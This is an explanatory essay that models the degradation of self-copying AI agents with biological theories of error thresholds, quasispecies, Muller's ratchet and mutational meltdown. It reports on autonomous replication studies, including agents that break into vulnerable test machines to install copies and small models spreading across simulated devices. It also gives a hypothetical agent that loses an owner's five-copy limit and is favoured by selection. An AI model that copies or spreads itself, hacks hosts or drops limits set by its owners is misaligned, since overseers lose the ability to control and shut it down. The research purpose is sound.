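# Error thresholds and self-repair in living systems as models for the degradation of AI agents that copy themselves

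## What a self-copying AI agent inherits, and what can go wrong with it

A self-copying AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that can set up working copies of itself on other machines without a person carrying out the steps. Safety researchers usually call this ability autonomous replication. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it as a model's ability to create and maintain copies of itself independently. Biologists have mostly studied these two abilities separately. Creating copies corresponds to reproduction, and maintaining them corresponds to what an organism does when it heals a wound or replaces worn-out cells. Biological theories of both bear on whether agents would get worse if they copied themselves for many generations, editing their own code and notes along the way. Nobody has yet been able to settle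 that question by observing such agents.

### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model only produces text, so ordinary software called the scaffold passes its output to tools such as a command line, returns the results to the model, and repeats this loop until the task ends. Most agents also have prompts, which are standing instructions in plain language, and many keep notes, which are files of information they will need later. An agent also depends on software that other people wrote, access rights such as passwords and paid accounts, and a host machine with enough memory to run everything.

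*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) requires that a copy be running, do everything the original does, and keep working if the original stops. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists the parts of a full replica as weights, application code and runtime environment (the installed software in which the code runs).

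Neither definition mentions notes, which is a real gap because copies can inherit them. The AI company Anthropic tested small models that left notes for later copies of themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that success at a setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Later copies did better because of the notes earlier copies had left.

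| Part | Does a copy inherit it? | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, if the agent has the file; no, if the model runs on a company's server | Further training shifts the numbers; a plain file copy leaves them alone |
| Scaffold, including tools | Yes | A person or the agent edits the code |
| Prompts and notes | Usually, if the copying takes them in | The agent adds to them and rewrites them, perhaps many times between copies |
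| Software it depends on | In part; a copy may install its own version | Outside maintainers release updates |
| Access rights | Sometimes; a password can travel and still open nothing at the other end | Owners revoke them, and some expire |
| Host machine | No | Hardware wears out, fills up and differs from place to place |

Pan and colleagues worked mainly with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because an agent built on a hosted model cannot copy the model. Such an agent can copy its scaffold and notes, but parent and offspring still send their requests to the same company's server. If the company switches that server off, both stop. In evolutionary terms, a hosted model is more like a shared environment than an inherited gene. When the company updates it, every agent that uses it changes on the same day, whatever its ancestry.

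Parts also differ in how easily a change can be undone. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, write the state of an agent at step *t* as θ(t) = (M, C, T, W), where M is the weights, C the prompts, memory and other text, T the tools, and W the code that organises the work. An agent that modifies itself then follows

θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), τ(t), r(t)),

where τ is the record of what the agent did during the step and r is the feedback on how it went. The function f is the editing procedure, and parts of f can themselves belong to θ, so an agent may edit the procedure by which it edits. Lin and colleagues point out that changes to text are discrete and reversible, whereas nobody can precisely roll back a change to the weights. That second claim needs a qualification. If someone has kept the earlier weight file, restoring it is trivial. What cannot be done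 is to subtract one bad lesson from weights that have since absorbed others. Much therefore depends on whether a reference copy exists, meaning a stored, unchanged version against which to check or restore the system.

### The record and the running system

The agent's weights, code and notes are its inherited record, which passes from parent to copy as a genome does in an organism. The process running on a machine at a given moment is the working system, which corresponds to the body. The record gives rise to the working system, which can be damaged while the record stays unchanged.

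A family recipe shows why the distinction matters. Someone copying the card for a cousin writes 300 grams of sugar instead of 200. This is a copying error in the inherited record, and every card made from the cousin's card will repeat it. Another evening, the oven thermostat sticks and the cake burns. The working system has failed, but the card is unchanged, and next week's cake will be fine. Later, a cook decides the recipe is better with less butter and changes the amount on the card. This change is deliberate and may or may not be an improvement, but later cards inherit it just as they inherit the sugar error.

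For an agent, the first kind of event would be a corrupted byte in a weight file, or a "not" that drops out when a model retypes its notes instead of copying the file. The second would be a process that has run out of memory, which a restart fixes. The third would be self-patching, in which an agent edits its own code, prompts, notes, tools or weights. Biologists use the word mutation for heritable changes. Here it covers both random copying errors and deliberate edits, because a descendant inherits both in the same way and an edit meant to improve the record may not do so.

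Damage to an organism's body mostly stays out of its genetic record, so a scar does not pass to its children. In an agent, a fault in the working system can more easily enter the record that its copies inherit. Suppose that a full disk makes a tool fail, and the agent writes in its notes that the tool is broken and should be avoided. Clearing the disk repairs the working system, but the note survives, and every later copy will avoid a tool that works. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem in computer security. Resetting a static agent returns it to its baseline, but a change that has reached an agent's long-term memory, tools or weights survives the reset.

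### Generations, fitness and faults

A generation is one round of copying, in which a parent makes its copies. A lineage is a chain of descent from an agent to one of its copies, then to one of that copy's copies, and so on. The number of generations is a poorer measure of change for agents than for bacteria, because an agent can rewrite its notes a thousand times between copyings. Two lineages of equal length may therefore have changed by very different amounts.

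Fitness, in the biologist's sense, is the average number of copies that go on to reproduce, and does not describe their quality. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) uses the same measure because an offspring that cannot reproduce contributes nothing to later generations. If an agent makes ten copies, of which seven never start and one starts but cannot copy itself, only the other two count toward its fitness.

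A fault is a change that makes the agent worse at some task or purpose, whether or not it reduces how many copies the agent leaves. In Hintze's experiments with tiny language models that reproduce with mutation, one fault did reduce the number. A copying error garbled the name under which a program saved its offspring's model, the surrounding system looked for the file under the proper name, and that branch ended. Other faults don't affect copying. Suppose an agent that keeps accounts for small businesses has picked up a wrong exchange rate in its notes. Its totals are off and its customers lose money, but it can still install itself on a new machine as well as before. Unless those customers act on the errors, it will leave as many copies as agents with the correct rate.

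Purging is the removal of faults from a population because their carriers leave fewer copies. Suppose that sound agents leave two viable copies each generation and faulty ones leave 1.8. The ratio of faulty to sound agents is then multiplied by 0.9 every generation, so after twenty generations a population that began with equal numbers has about twelve faulty agents for every hundred sound ones. A tenth fewer copies is enough, even if the faulty agents aren't failing in any obvious way. If faulty agents leave as many viable copies as sound ones, the factor is 1 and the ratio changes only by chance.

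Some faults make an agent copy itself more than a sound agent does. If an owner instructs an agent to stop after five copies, a descendant that loses this instruction is defective from the owner's point of view, but the defect lets it make more copies. Selection, which would otherwise purge defective agents, then favors this one over its sound relatives.

### What agents have been able to copy

Pan and colleagues tested 32 AI systems in March 2025 and found that 11 could make a running, separate copy of themselves with no human help. The success rate rose with the size of the model, from 10% of attempts at 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) to 70% at 123 billion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, was more cautious. It concluded that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent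 cloud computers, and that persistence (continued operation despite attempts at shutdown) had occurred only in certain laboratory settings. The two findings are compatible because Pan and colleagues gave their systems a target machine they could already access.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues removed part of that help. Their agents had to break into vulnerable test machines before installing a copy there, and a successful copy could repeat the process against a new target, forming a short lineage. Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in copying its own weights in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but it installed Qwen because it could not access its own weights. The higher figure therefore measures Opus's skill at installation, which the copy did not inherit.

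*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's October 2026 tests of whether small models could spread across cheap household devices. Models of up to 30 billion parameters managed many of the separate steps but made mistakes when they had to string them together. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle on a simulated network and reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the testing software had launched the programs, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Zhou and Freeman had already called the result an upper bound because no login was required. More important for inheritance, the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because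 the simulated devices were too small for it, which The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists among the stated limits. Damage to the models on the devices would therefore not have impaired the model directing the copying.

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator made of small models to double in number every few days. If generations were about that long, a lineage would pass through roughly a hundred in a year.

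By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a population of self-copying agents that sustained itself unattended outside a test. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says AI break-ins and break-outs have already happened but classes full escape as hypothetical. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Anthropic's paper: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

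People who think in evolutionary terms disagree about how near such a population might be. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thinks that warnings of its closeness are overstated. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that AI systems have already copied themselves without an explicit prompt to do so. They grant that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but argue that it opens the way to evolution. The demonstrations support their claim about copying but don't settle whether evolution would follow, because evolution needs variation that descendants inherit, and an exact copy of a weight file supplies none.

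### Accumulation or purging

If a population of agents copied itself for hundreds of generations, faults might accumulate in its records. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, each copy inherits the faults in its parent's record, and an agent that repairs itself may do so with faulty judgement. Selection might instead purge the faults, because agents with damaged records would copy themselves less often or not at all, and sound ones would replace them. In Anthropic's experiment with notes, later copies did better than the first, but the task was setup, which a copy must manage in order to exist, so the improvement is little evidence that notes on other subjects would also improve.

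Three theories that predate language models bear on the choice of what a self-copying agent passes on. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined a living thing by autopoiesis, the continual production of its own components and boundary, which makes self-maintenance central and reproduction secondary. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could reproduce itself, and concluded that it would need a description of itself, which it would use as instructions for building its offspring and also copy into the offspring. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately such a description must be copied, and found an error threshold, a mutation rate above which selection can no longer keep the best version in the population.

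## The error threshold: how much information copying can preserve

Manfred Eigen published his calculation in 1971, as part of a theory of how evolution could have begun among molecules before cells existed. He considered strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. RNA is made of four kinds of units, called nucleotides, and their order carries information much as a string of digits does. Strands serve as templates for new strands and compete for a limited supply of nucleotides. A strand that copies faster than its rivals will spread, but some of its copies will contain errors, and the longer the strand, the larger the share that do. Eigen worked out how long a strand can be before copying errors destroy the best version faster than selection multiplies it.

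### A model with two classes

Eigen's full model has an equation for every possible sequence. Most of the important results also follow from a simpler version with two classes. One class is the master sequence, which is the fittest, and the other is all its mutants, which the model treats as equally fit.

Suppose the master has L digits and the copying process gets each digit right with probability q, independently of the others. A whole copy is then correct with probability Q = q^L. Suppose also that the master makes σ copies in the time a mutant makes one; σ is the master's superiority. If the master makes up a fraction x of the population, it produces σx copies in a generation, of which σQx are correct, while the mutants produce 1 − x. The master's share of the next generation is therefore

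x′ = σQx / (σx + 1 − x).

This leaves out mutants that happen to mutate back into the master, which are very rare when sequences are long. The share stops changing when σx + 1 − x equals σQ, which gives

x* = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1).

That number is positive only if σQ is greater than 1, so the master persists only if σ × q^L > 1. Taking logarithms gives L < ln σ / (−ln q), and when errors are rare this is very nearly

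L < ln σ / (1 − q).

With σ = 10, the master survives even if almost nine in ten of its copies are faulty, because the accurate copies are enough to keep pace with the mutants. But the master disappears abruptly once its sequence is too long. With the same σ and one error per hundred digits, a master of 100 digits settles at about 30% of the population, one of 200 digits settles at just under 4%, and one of 230 digits disappears.

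Musso and Feverati (2011), in *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*, set out the full model from which this is a simplification. If xᵢ is the share of sequence i, then

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ AⱼQᵢⱼxⱼ − Dᵢxᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ (Aⱼ − Dⱼ)xⱼ,

where Aⱼ is the rate at which sequence j copies, Dᵢ the rate at which sequence i decays, and Qᵢⱼ the probability that copying j yields i. The last term keeps the total constant. Below the threshold, the solution is a cloud of mutants around the master, which mutation keeps producing and selection keeps thinning out. Eigen and the chemist Peter Schuster called this cloud a quasispecies. Above the threshold every sequence becomes almost equally common, and the population no longer holds any information about which sequence was good.

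The table gives the longest sequence that selection can hold, by the approximate formula.

| Errors per digit copied | σ = 2 | σ = 10 | σ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 230 | 690 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 23,000 | 69,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 690 million | 2.3 billion | 6.9 billion |

The length limit depends far more on copying accuracy than on the master's superiority. Raising the superiority from 10 to 1,000 only triples the limit, while making copying a hundred times more accurate raises it a hundredfold. RNA viruses make very roughly one error per 10,000 digits copied, and most have genomes of about that length. Cells make something like one error per billion digits when they copy their DNA, and their genomes range from millions to billions of digits.

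Superiority, like fitness, depends only on the number of viable copies. In the earlier example, sound agents leave two viable copies and faulty ones leave 1.8, so σ is 1.11 and ln σ is about 0.105. At one error per 10,000 digits, selection could preserve about 1,050 digits of whatever gives the sound agents their advantage. An error in the exchange rate in the bookkeeping agent's notes doesn't change the number of viable copies, so σ is 1, ln σ is 0, and selection can't preserve any digits. Only error-free copying would preserve that part of the record, and a computer duplicating a weights file comes very close to error-free.

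### Eigen's paradox

Modern cells reach one error in a billion by correcting mistakes both during and after copying. When the protein that copies DNA attaches a wrong nucleotide, the loose end fits badly and copying stalls. A second site on the protein then cuts off the last nucleotide, and copying resumes. After this step, called proofreading, other proteins scan the new strand for mismatches and repair them. The effects of these stages multiply, so if the first attempt lets one error in 100,000 through, proofreading catches 99 in every 100 of those, and the later repair catches 99 in every 100 of what remains, the final rate is one in a billion. Each stage of checking makes the maximum length that copying can preserve a hundred times greater.

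The genome must also encode the checking machinery. In the bacterium *E. coli* the gene for the main copying protein alone is about 3,500 digits long, and the cell needs many more genes to turn any gene into protein. A molecule that copies with one error in a hundred could not hold 3,500 digits even with a superiority of 1,000. So a genome must already be copied accurately before it can hold the genes for accurate copying. This is Eigen's paradox, and it leaves the origin of accurate copying unexplained.

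Eigen and Schuster proposed the hypercycle as a way around this limit. It is a ring of molecules, each short enough to stay within the limit, in which each molecule helps the next to copy. The ring could hold more information than any single member. The biologist John Maynard Smith objected that a mutant which accepted help without passing any on would spread and ruin the ring. Later theorists mostly answer this by enclosing the molecules in compartments, so that a group with too many such mutants does worse than its neighbours.

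Another way out would be a copier that proofreads without extra genes. *A polymerase ribozyme increases copying fidelity through pyrophosphate-mediated RNA repair* (Kent, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a crude form of this in a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction as an enzyme does. The ribozyme copies RNA and releases a small molecule called pyrophosphate with each nucleotide it adds. Flooding the reaction with pyrophosphate sometimes reversed the last step and removed the newest nucleotide. Many wrong nucleotides block further copying, so they stay exposed at the end of the strand, where they can be removed. Removing them can also prevent further errors, since with one kind of mismatch left in place, over 60% of the strands that did grow longer had a second error right after it. Copies covering 98% of the ribozyme's own length appeared only in reactions with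 pyrophosphate, though copying ran about five times slower.

### RNA copiers on either side of the limit

*RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA* (Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce, 2024) reports the most direct test of the threshold so far. Two RNA-copying ribozymes from the same laboratory lineage, the older 52-2 and its descendant 71-89, each copied a third ribozyme, the hammerhead, which cuts RNA. Copying an RNA strand produces its complement, which must be copied again to restore the original sequence. Over both steps, 52-2 copied 81.4% of nucleotides correctly and 71-89 copied 89.1%. In each of eight rounds, the new hammerheads hung from magnetic beads by a piece of RNA that a working hammerhead could cut, and those that cut themselves loose went on to the next round.

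With the older copier, more than half of the hammerheads had at least five mutations by round three, and most had more than ten by round six. By round eight their cutting activity was barely detectable. The newer copier was less than eight percentage points more accurate, but with it the hammerheads still averaged fewer than five mutations after eight rounds. The population kept its activity, and new variants fitter than the original took over.

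The formula is less good at predicting where the threshold lies. Each cycle copied 27 digits of the hammerhead. If all of them mattered, the newer copier would need σ above 23 and the older one σ above 260. But only 10 of the 27 tolerate no change, and if only those mattered, the figures would be about 3 and 8. The true values lie somewhere between, because a mutation elsewhere may do a little harm or none. Papastavrou and colleagues make the same point with a cruder rule, that errors per digit should stay below 1/L. For 27 digits this allows 3.7%, and the newer copier's error rate of 10.9% is about three times that, yet the hammerhead survived. L therefore has to count only the digits that matter to reproduction, and that number is hard to know in advance.

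The experiment had weaknesses, including that it followed only one lineage per copier. The older copier also needed four times as much magnesium, which itself lowers accuracy, so the experiment compared two copying systems and did not isolate the effect of q. Protein enzymes multiplied the survivors between rounds, though a control showed that this step did not favour particular sequences. Readers who know Eigen's theory would still find the result credible, but it was shown for only one small molecule.

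The winning hammerheads could still cut, but they were between 1.5 and 3 times worse at it than the original. Selection favored them because the copier could copy them more easily, and the three fastest growing were four to nine times fitter overall.

Neither copier could copy itself. The newer one is 182 digits long, but with σ = 10 its accuracy would sustain only about 20. Papastavrou and colleagues estimate that 97 to 98% accuracy would be enough under suitable selection, again because many of its digits tolerate change. Szokoli, Hingey and colleagues reported in *Cryo-EM of a nucleotide-polymerizing ribozyme enables its predictive improvement* (August 2026) that no ribozyme could yet copy itself from single nucleotides.

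A copier can also get closer to staying within the limit by being short. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) searched about ten trillion random RNA sequences and, after further evolution and trimming, produced QT45, a copier 45 nucleotides long. Earlier RNA copiers had 150 to 300. QT45 works in ice at −7 °C and joins nucleotides in blocks of three. From a mixture of all 64 possible blocks, it made its complementary strand with 94.1% accuracy. In a separate reaction, it made a copy of itself from that complement when given the right blocks and one helper block of six nucleotides. Each reaction yielded about 0.2% in 72 days. At the 117-day half-life measured under standard conditions, about a third of the ribozymes would break down in that time, so QT45 could not yet sustain a population.

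QT45's accuracy also falls short. Gianni and colleagues measured how well nearly all of its single and double mutants worked and put the results into a quasispecies model. At the accuracy they observed, working variants would make up less than 0.5% of the population. At 97.4%, which a larger copier has reached, they would make up about 12%. QT45's short length also makes it more vulnerable to mutation. Almost every digit affects how well it works, and its worst single mutants did far worse than those of a copier more than five times its size. Trimming a sequence lowers L, but maybe by less than the number of digits removed, because the first digits to go are the ones that mattered least.

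### Programs that grow until copying stops them

Musso and Feverati looked for the threshold in software. They evolved Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of instructions. Each run started with 300 machines, each with one state (a row of the table), and lasted 50,000 generations. The simulation added blank states and changed table entries at random, then drew the machines in pairs. In each pair, the machine whose output better matched the binary digits of π made two copies, and the other made none. They ran each of 187 combinations of growth and mutation rates twenty times, for 3,740 runs in all.

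A winner in these contests leaves two copies, so σ is in effect 2, and the best machines should persist only if at least half of their copies are free of harmful mutations. An instruction that never runs can change without consequence, so only the active ones count. With three entries in each instruction, the largest number a population can hold is

N = ln 2 / (−3 ln(1 − p)),

where p is the mutation rate per entry. At the highest rate they tried, 0.735%, this allows about 31 active instructions, and at the lowest, 0.0049%, about 4,700. The evolved machines seldom exceeded the limit for their rate. Where both rates were high they grew quickly towards it and then stopped improving, and their scores levelled off with them. The best scores came at an intermediate mutation rate. When mutation was rarer, selection had too little variety to work on, and when it was more common, the machines could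 not hold enough code.

The populations therefore tended to move towards the threshold. More active code usually meant a better score (the correlation was 0.95), so selection kept adding it until copying errors prevented further growth. A population at that point would lose functions it already has if its error rate rose. The simulation copied the machines at an error rate that no mutation could alter. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that a self-copying agent could damage its own copying routine, which could lower q as well as the agent's performance.

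### Losing the best sequence without dying out

Some virologists have tried to push viruses over the threshold. Ribavirin, an antiviral drug, resembles the normal nucleotides closely enough for a virus's copying enzyme to build it into new genomes, where it later pairs with the wrong nucleotides. Crotty and colleagues (2001) reported in *RNA virus error catastrophe* that a dose that raised mutation in poliovirus 9.7-fold made its genomes 99.3% less infectious after a single round of infection. They concluded that ordinary poliovirus already mutates at close to the highest rate it can tolerate.

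Virology Blog's *Pushing viruses over the error threshold* describes a poliovirus that resists ribavirin because of one altered amino acid in its copying enzyme. The altered enzyme makes fewer errors even without the drug. This also suggests that ribavirin works mainly by increasing copying errors, since more accurate copying would be an unlikely defence against a drug that worked mainly in another way.

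The experiment shows that extra mutations can destroy a virus, but Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) argue in *Quasispecies Made Simple* that it does not show Eigen's threshold. They argue that killing a virus with mutations is an extinction, which has its own threshold. Eigen's condition compares the master with its mutants. When σQ drops below 1, living mutants replace the master, and the population may be as large as before. Extinction depends on absolute numbers. If an individual with no faults leaves R copies, and Q here is the chance that a copy carries no lethal mutation, the population shrinks when R × Q is less than 1.

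A virus can lose its master sequence without dying out. Suppose the master makes 1,000 copies, 5% of them correct, and each mutant makes 100. Then σQ is 0.5, which is below 1, so the master will be lost while the mutants go on multiplying by up to a hundred at a time. In the poliovirus experiment, the damaged genomes mostly failed to infect anything. The fall in infectivity to 0.7% is about what one would expect if each genome carried five lethal changes on average, since e^−5 is 0.7%. Genomes with lethal changes leave no descendants, so they do not displace a master.

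The error threshold and the extinction threshold are easy to confuse because they can share a formula. Velten, Pinheiro and Castro e Silva (2024), in *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics*, derive L < ln σ / p, where p is the error rate per digit, from a model in which each organism leaves σ offspring and every offspring with an error dies. Because σ is a number of offspring, this limit is an extinction threshold. They simulated populations of 1,000 organisms with σ = 2 and p = 0.01, at lengths of 68, 69, 70 and 71. The formula gives a limit of 69.3, yet the population of length 69 slowly died out because the formula is an approximation for rare errors. The exact limit, ln 2 / (−ln 0.99), is 68.97.

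Velten and colleagues then assume that an organism survives one error per copying and dies only from two or more. For the same σ and p, solving their survival condition raises the maximum length from 68 digits to 167. The assumption is generous because a survivor with one error reproduces as though it had none. This is closer to an organism that repairs itself between generations than to one that accumulates damage.

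In Papastavrou and colleagues' experiment, the older copier's lineage lost nearly all ability to cut RNA but still went on to the next round every time. Inactive molecules kept being copied because some of the tethers broke by themselves and a little uncut material probably got through. A population of agents could likewise stay large after losing the skills its makers wanted.

### Landscapes without a threshold

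The sharp limit also depends on the fitness landscape, the rule that assigns a fitness to each sequence. Eigen's calculation uses a landscape with a single peak, where one sequence is the fittest and all its mutants are equally less fit. Musso and Feverati note that the sudden transition appears for some landscapes, and mathematicians have constructed others that don't have one.

In the extreme case, every mutation is lethal. The master sequence then has no competitors, so σ is infinite and mutants cannot displace it at any error rate. Copying errors can only cause extinction, which is the outcome Velten and colleagues' model describes.

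A gentler landscape removes the limit on length in a different way. Suppose each wrong digit cuts reproduction by a tenth, whatever the other digits are, and copying gets one digit in a hundred wrong. At any one position, selection then removes wrong digits as fast as copying adds them when 0.01 / 0.1, or 10%, of the population has a wrong digit there. That holds for a sequence of a hundred digits or a hundred thousand, because selection acts on each position separately. The error rate per digit only has to be smaller than the fraction by which one error cuts reproduction. Such a population keeps most of its information but has few flawless copies, if any. At a length of 100, fewer than three individuals in 100,000 would have every digit right. A population of 10,000 would often have none, and more information could then be lost by chance, a process called Muller's ratchet.

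Copying errors probably affect parts of an agent's record differently. A wrong character in a program's code often stops the program, much as in a fitness landscape where mutants die. A file of notes more likely degrades gradually as errors accumulate in its entries. If so, it would be a mistake to use one threshold for the whole agent, even if someone could measure q and σ for it.

Bull and colleagues add that a single fitness landscape can have several thresholds, so that a population loses its best type at one error rate and its second best at a higher one. They also show that the threshold shifts when many sequences do the same job. This redundancy can change which type wins. Suppose type A makes 1.5 copies for each copy of type B, but 80% of mutations ruin A and only 30% ruin the more redundant B. If copying introduces U mutations per genome on average, A multiplies in proportion to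 1.5 × e^(−0.8U) and B to e^(−0.3U). A wins as long as U is below 0.81. At U = 2, the relative rates are 0.30 for A and 0.55 for B, so B takes over.

Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they called survival of the flattest, in their 2001 paper *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*. They used Avida, software in which populations of small computer programs compete for processor time and copy themselves one instruction at a time, with occasional random errors. Unlike the Turing machines, these programs contain the instructions for their own copying, so an error can damage their ability to copy themselves as well as their other functions.

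Wilke and colleagues started with 40 ancestral programs and evolved two populations from each, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program that came to dominate at the low rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high rate. The two programs in each of these pairs then competed directly at a range of mutation rates. The fast copier won when mutation was low, and in all 12 pairs the slow one won once mutation was high enough. The slow programs had lower but flatter fitness peaks, where a random change was less likely to do harm.

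The test left out the other 28 pairs because their members were too close in speed, so the result doesn't show how often high mutation produces a slow, robust type. It does show that when copies are seldom intact, the speed of an intact copy doesn't reliably predict which lineage will last. An agent that rewrites its notes and code many times between copyings could also seldom produce intact copies. If so, the lineages that did best would be those whose records still worked after a bad edit.

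## How faults build up in small populations even when copying is good

Eigen's formula for the error threshold is valid only for an infinitely large population, as Moss de Oliveira, Alves and Sá Martins note in *Evolution and Ageing*. In an infinite population, a type that makes up one in a million individuals still has infinitely many members, but in a population of 10,000 it usually has none. A finite population can therefore lose its best records even when it copies well enough to stay below the threshold, because chance can wipe out records that only a few individuals carry.

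### Mutation load

Let U be the average number of new harmful mutations in each copy of the whole inherited record, and let s be the fraction by which each mutation cuts the number of viable copies an individual leaves. With s = 0.1, an individual with one fault leaves 90% as many copies as an unmutated one, and an individual with two leaves 81%. *How often does the ratchet click?* (Etheridge, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger, 2007) describes the standard model, which John Haigh published in 1978. The population stays at N individuals, and each member of a new generation draws a parent at random, with fitter parents more likely to be drawn. Faults are never removed, so each member inherits all of its parent's faults and gains a random number of new ones that averages U.

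If new faults occur independently, at an average of U per copy, a fraction e^(−U) of copies have none. When the population is in balance, unmutated individuals make up for their faulty copies by leaving e^U copies for every one that the average individual leaves. Average fitness is therefore e^(−U) times that of an unmutated individual. At U = 0.5 this is 0.61, and biologists call the 39% reduction the mutation load. The load doesn't depend on s, the fitness lost to each fault, because severe faults do more harm but disappear sooner, and the two effects cancel.

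The number of faults does depend on s. Each generation adds U faults to the average individual and selection removes a fraction s of those already there, so the average settles at U/s. In a very large population the faults per individual follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent events, and the expected number of individuals with none is

n₀ = N × e^(−U/s).

In a population of N = 10,000, with U = 0.5 new faults per copy and each fault reducing fitness by s = 0.1, the average individual has five faults and about 67 individuals have none. If each fault does half as much harm, the average rises to ten and the expected number without faults, n₀, falls to 0.45. A class with an expected size below one can't last, so the population soon has no unmutated members, although the load formula gives a 39% loss of mean fitness in both cases.

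### Muller's ratchet

The geneticist Hermann Muller pointed out in 1964 that a population without sex can't easily recover when chance removes its least mutated class. That class could come back only if a mutation reversed an earlier one, which is very rare. Chance can also remove the most mutated class, but, as *The Ratchet and the Red Queen* explains, new mutations in the next-worst class soon refill it. Losing the last unmutated individual is the first click of the ratchet. Those with one fault are then the best available, and chance can remove them too.

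*Muller's ratchet clicks in finite time* (2013) proves that the best class eventually disappears at any population size, any mutation rate above zero and any degree of harm. The proof doesn't say how soon. One way to lose the class is for every copy in a generation to pick up a fault, and with N = 10,000 and U = 0.5 the chance of that is about one in 10^4050. The practical issue is therefore the rate, for which nobody has an exact formula. Etheridge and colleagues offer a rule of thumb based on the quantity

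γ = U / (s × ln(NU)).

When γ is below 0.5, clicks are exponentially rare. Between 0.5 and 1, the time between clicks is roughly proportional to n₀, and above 1, clicks are very frequent.

| Harm per fault (s) | Average faults (U/s) | Expected unmutated (n₀) | γ | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 821 | 0.29 | Very rare |
| 0.1 | 5 | 67 | 0.59 | Occasional |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.45 | 1.17 | Very frequent |

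*For N = 10,000 and U = 0.5.*

The rule also gives the mildest fault that selection can hold back, since γ falls below 0.5 when s exceeds 2U / ln(NU). This threshold is about 12% for the population in the table. A population 100 times larger would lower it only to about 8%, whereas cutting U tenfold would lower it to 1.6%. As with Eigen's limit on length, copying accuracy matters far more than the other terms. The rule is approximate, and Etheridge and colleagues found that clicks change from rare to frequent at a higher γ when NU is very large.

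Mild faults are therefore the ones that accumulate. A fault that reduces an agent's number of copies by only 1% counts as mild, even if it ruins the agent's work for its customers.

Accurate copying slows the ratchet but doesn't stop it. In *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet*, Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger (2026) simulated populations of 10,000 in which 96% of copies gained no new fault (U = 0.04) and each fault reduced fitness by 1% (s = 0.01). With mutation and selection in balance, about 183 individuals would be expected to have no faults, and each run started near that balance. Within 2,000 generations, 942 of the 1,000 runs had lost all their fault-free individuals.

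Even a best class of 183 recovers slowly after chance losses. *Fluctuations of fitness distributions and the rate of Muller's ratchet* (Neher and Shraiman, 2012) traces this to a delay. Selection favours the best class only relative to average fitness, and when that class shrinks, the average falls slowly, because the missing descendants would have spread gradually through the other classes. Until the average falls, selection does little to restore the best class. The average takes roughly 1/s generations to fall, or about a hundred in Heinzel and colleagues' simulation. Neher and Shraiman conclude that the ratchet's speed depends on n₀ × s. Earlier work had shown that clicks become exponentially rare only when this product, which was 1.8 in the simulation, is well above 1.

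The ratchet can matter even in a large population, because the best strain may have very few members. In the last row of the table, a population of 10,000 is expected to have less than one member of its best strain. Bagnoli and Bezzi's *Eigen's error threshold and mutational meltdown in a quasispecies model*, however, leaves the ratchet out because the time to lose a strain grows exponentially with the strain's size, and concludes that the ratchet matters only in very small populations.

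### Mutational meltdown

Haigh's model keeps the population at N no matter how many faults its members carry. Michael Lynch and Wilfried Gabriel dropped that assumption in 1990, in *Mutation Load and the Survival of Small Populations*. In their model, each fault lowers an individual's chance of surviving to reproduce, each survivor can produce R offspring, and the environment has room for K individuals. As faults accumulate, fewer individuals survive. Once the survivors can no longer fill all K places, the population shrinks, chance grows stronger relative to selection, and faults accumulate faster. Lynch and Gabriel called this a mutational meltdown.

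One set of simulations used values estimated from fruit flies, U = 0.6 and s = 0.025, with K = 32 and R at least as large. Individuals gained about 0.45 faults per generation, so selection stopped only a quarter of the new ones. Extinctions began once average survival fell below 25%, which takes about 55 faults per individual, or roughly 120 generations. Nearly every population died out within the next 150 generations. The extinction times varied little (their standard deviation was 13% of the mean) because the steady arrival of faults largely determined when populations died out.

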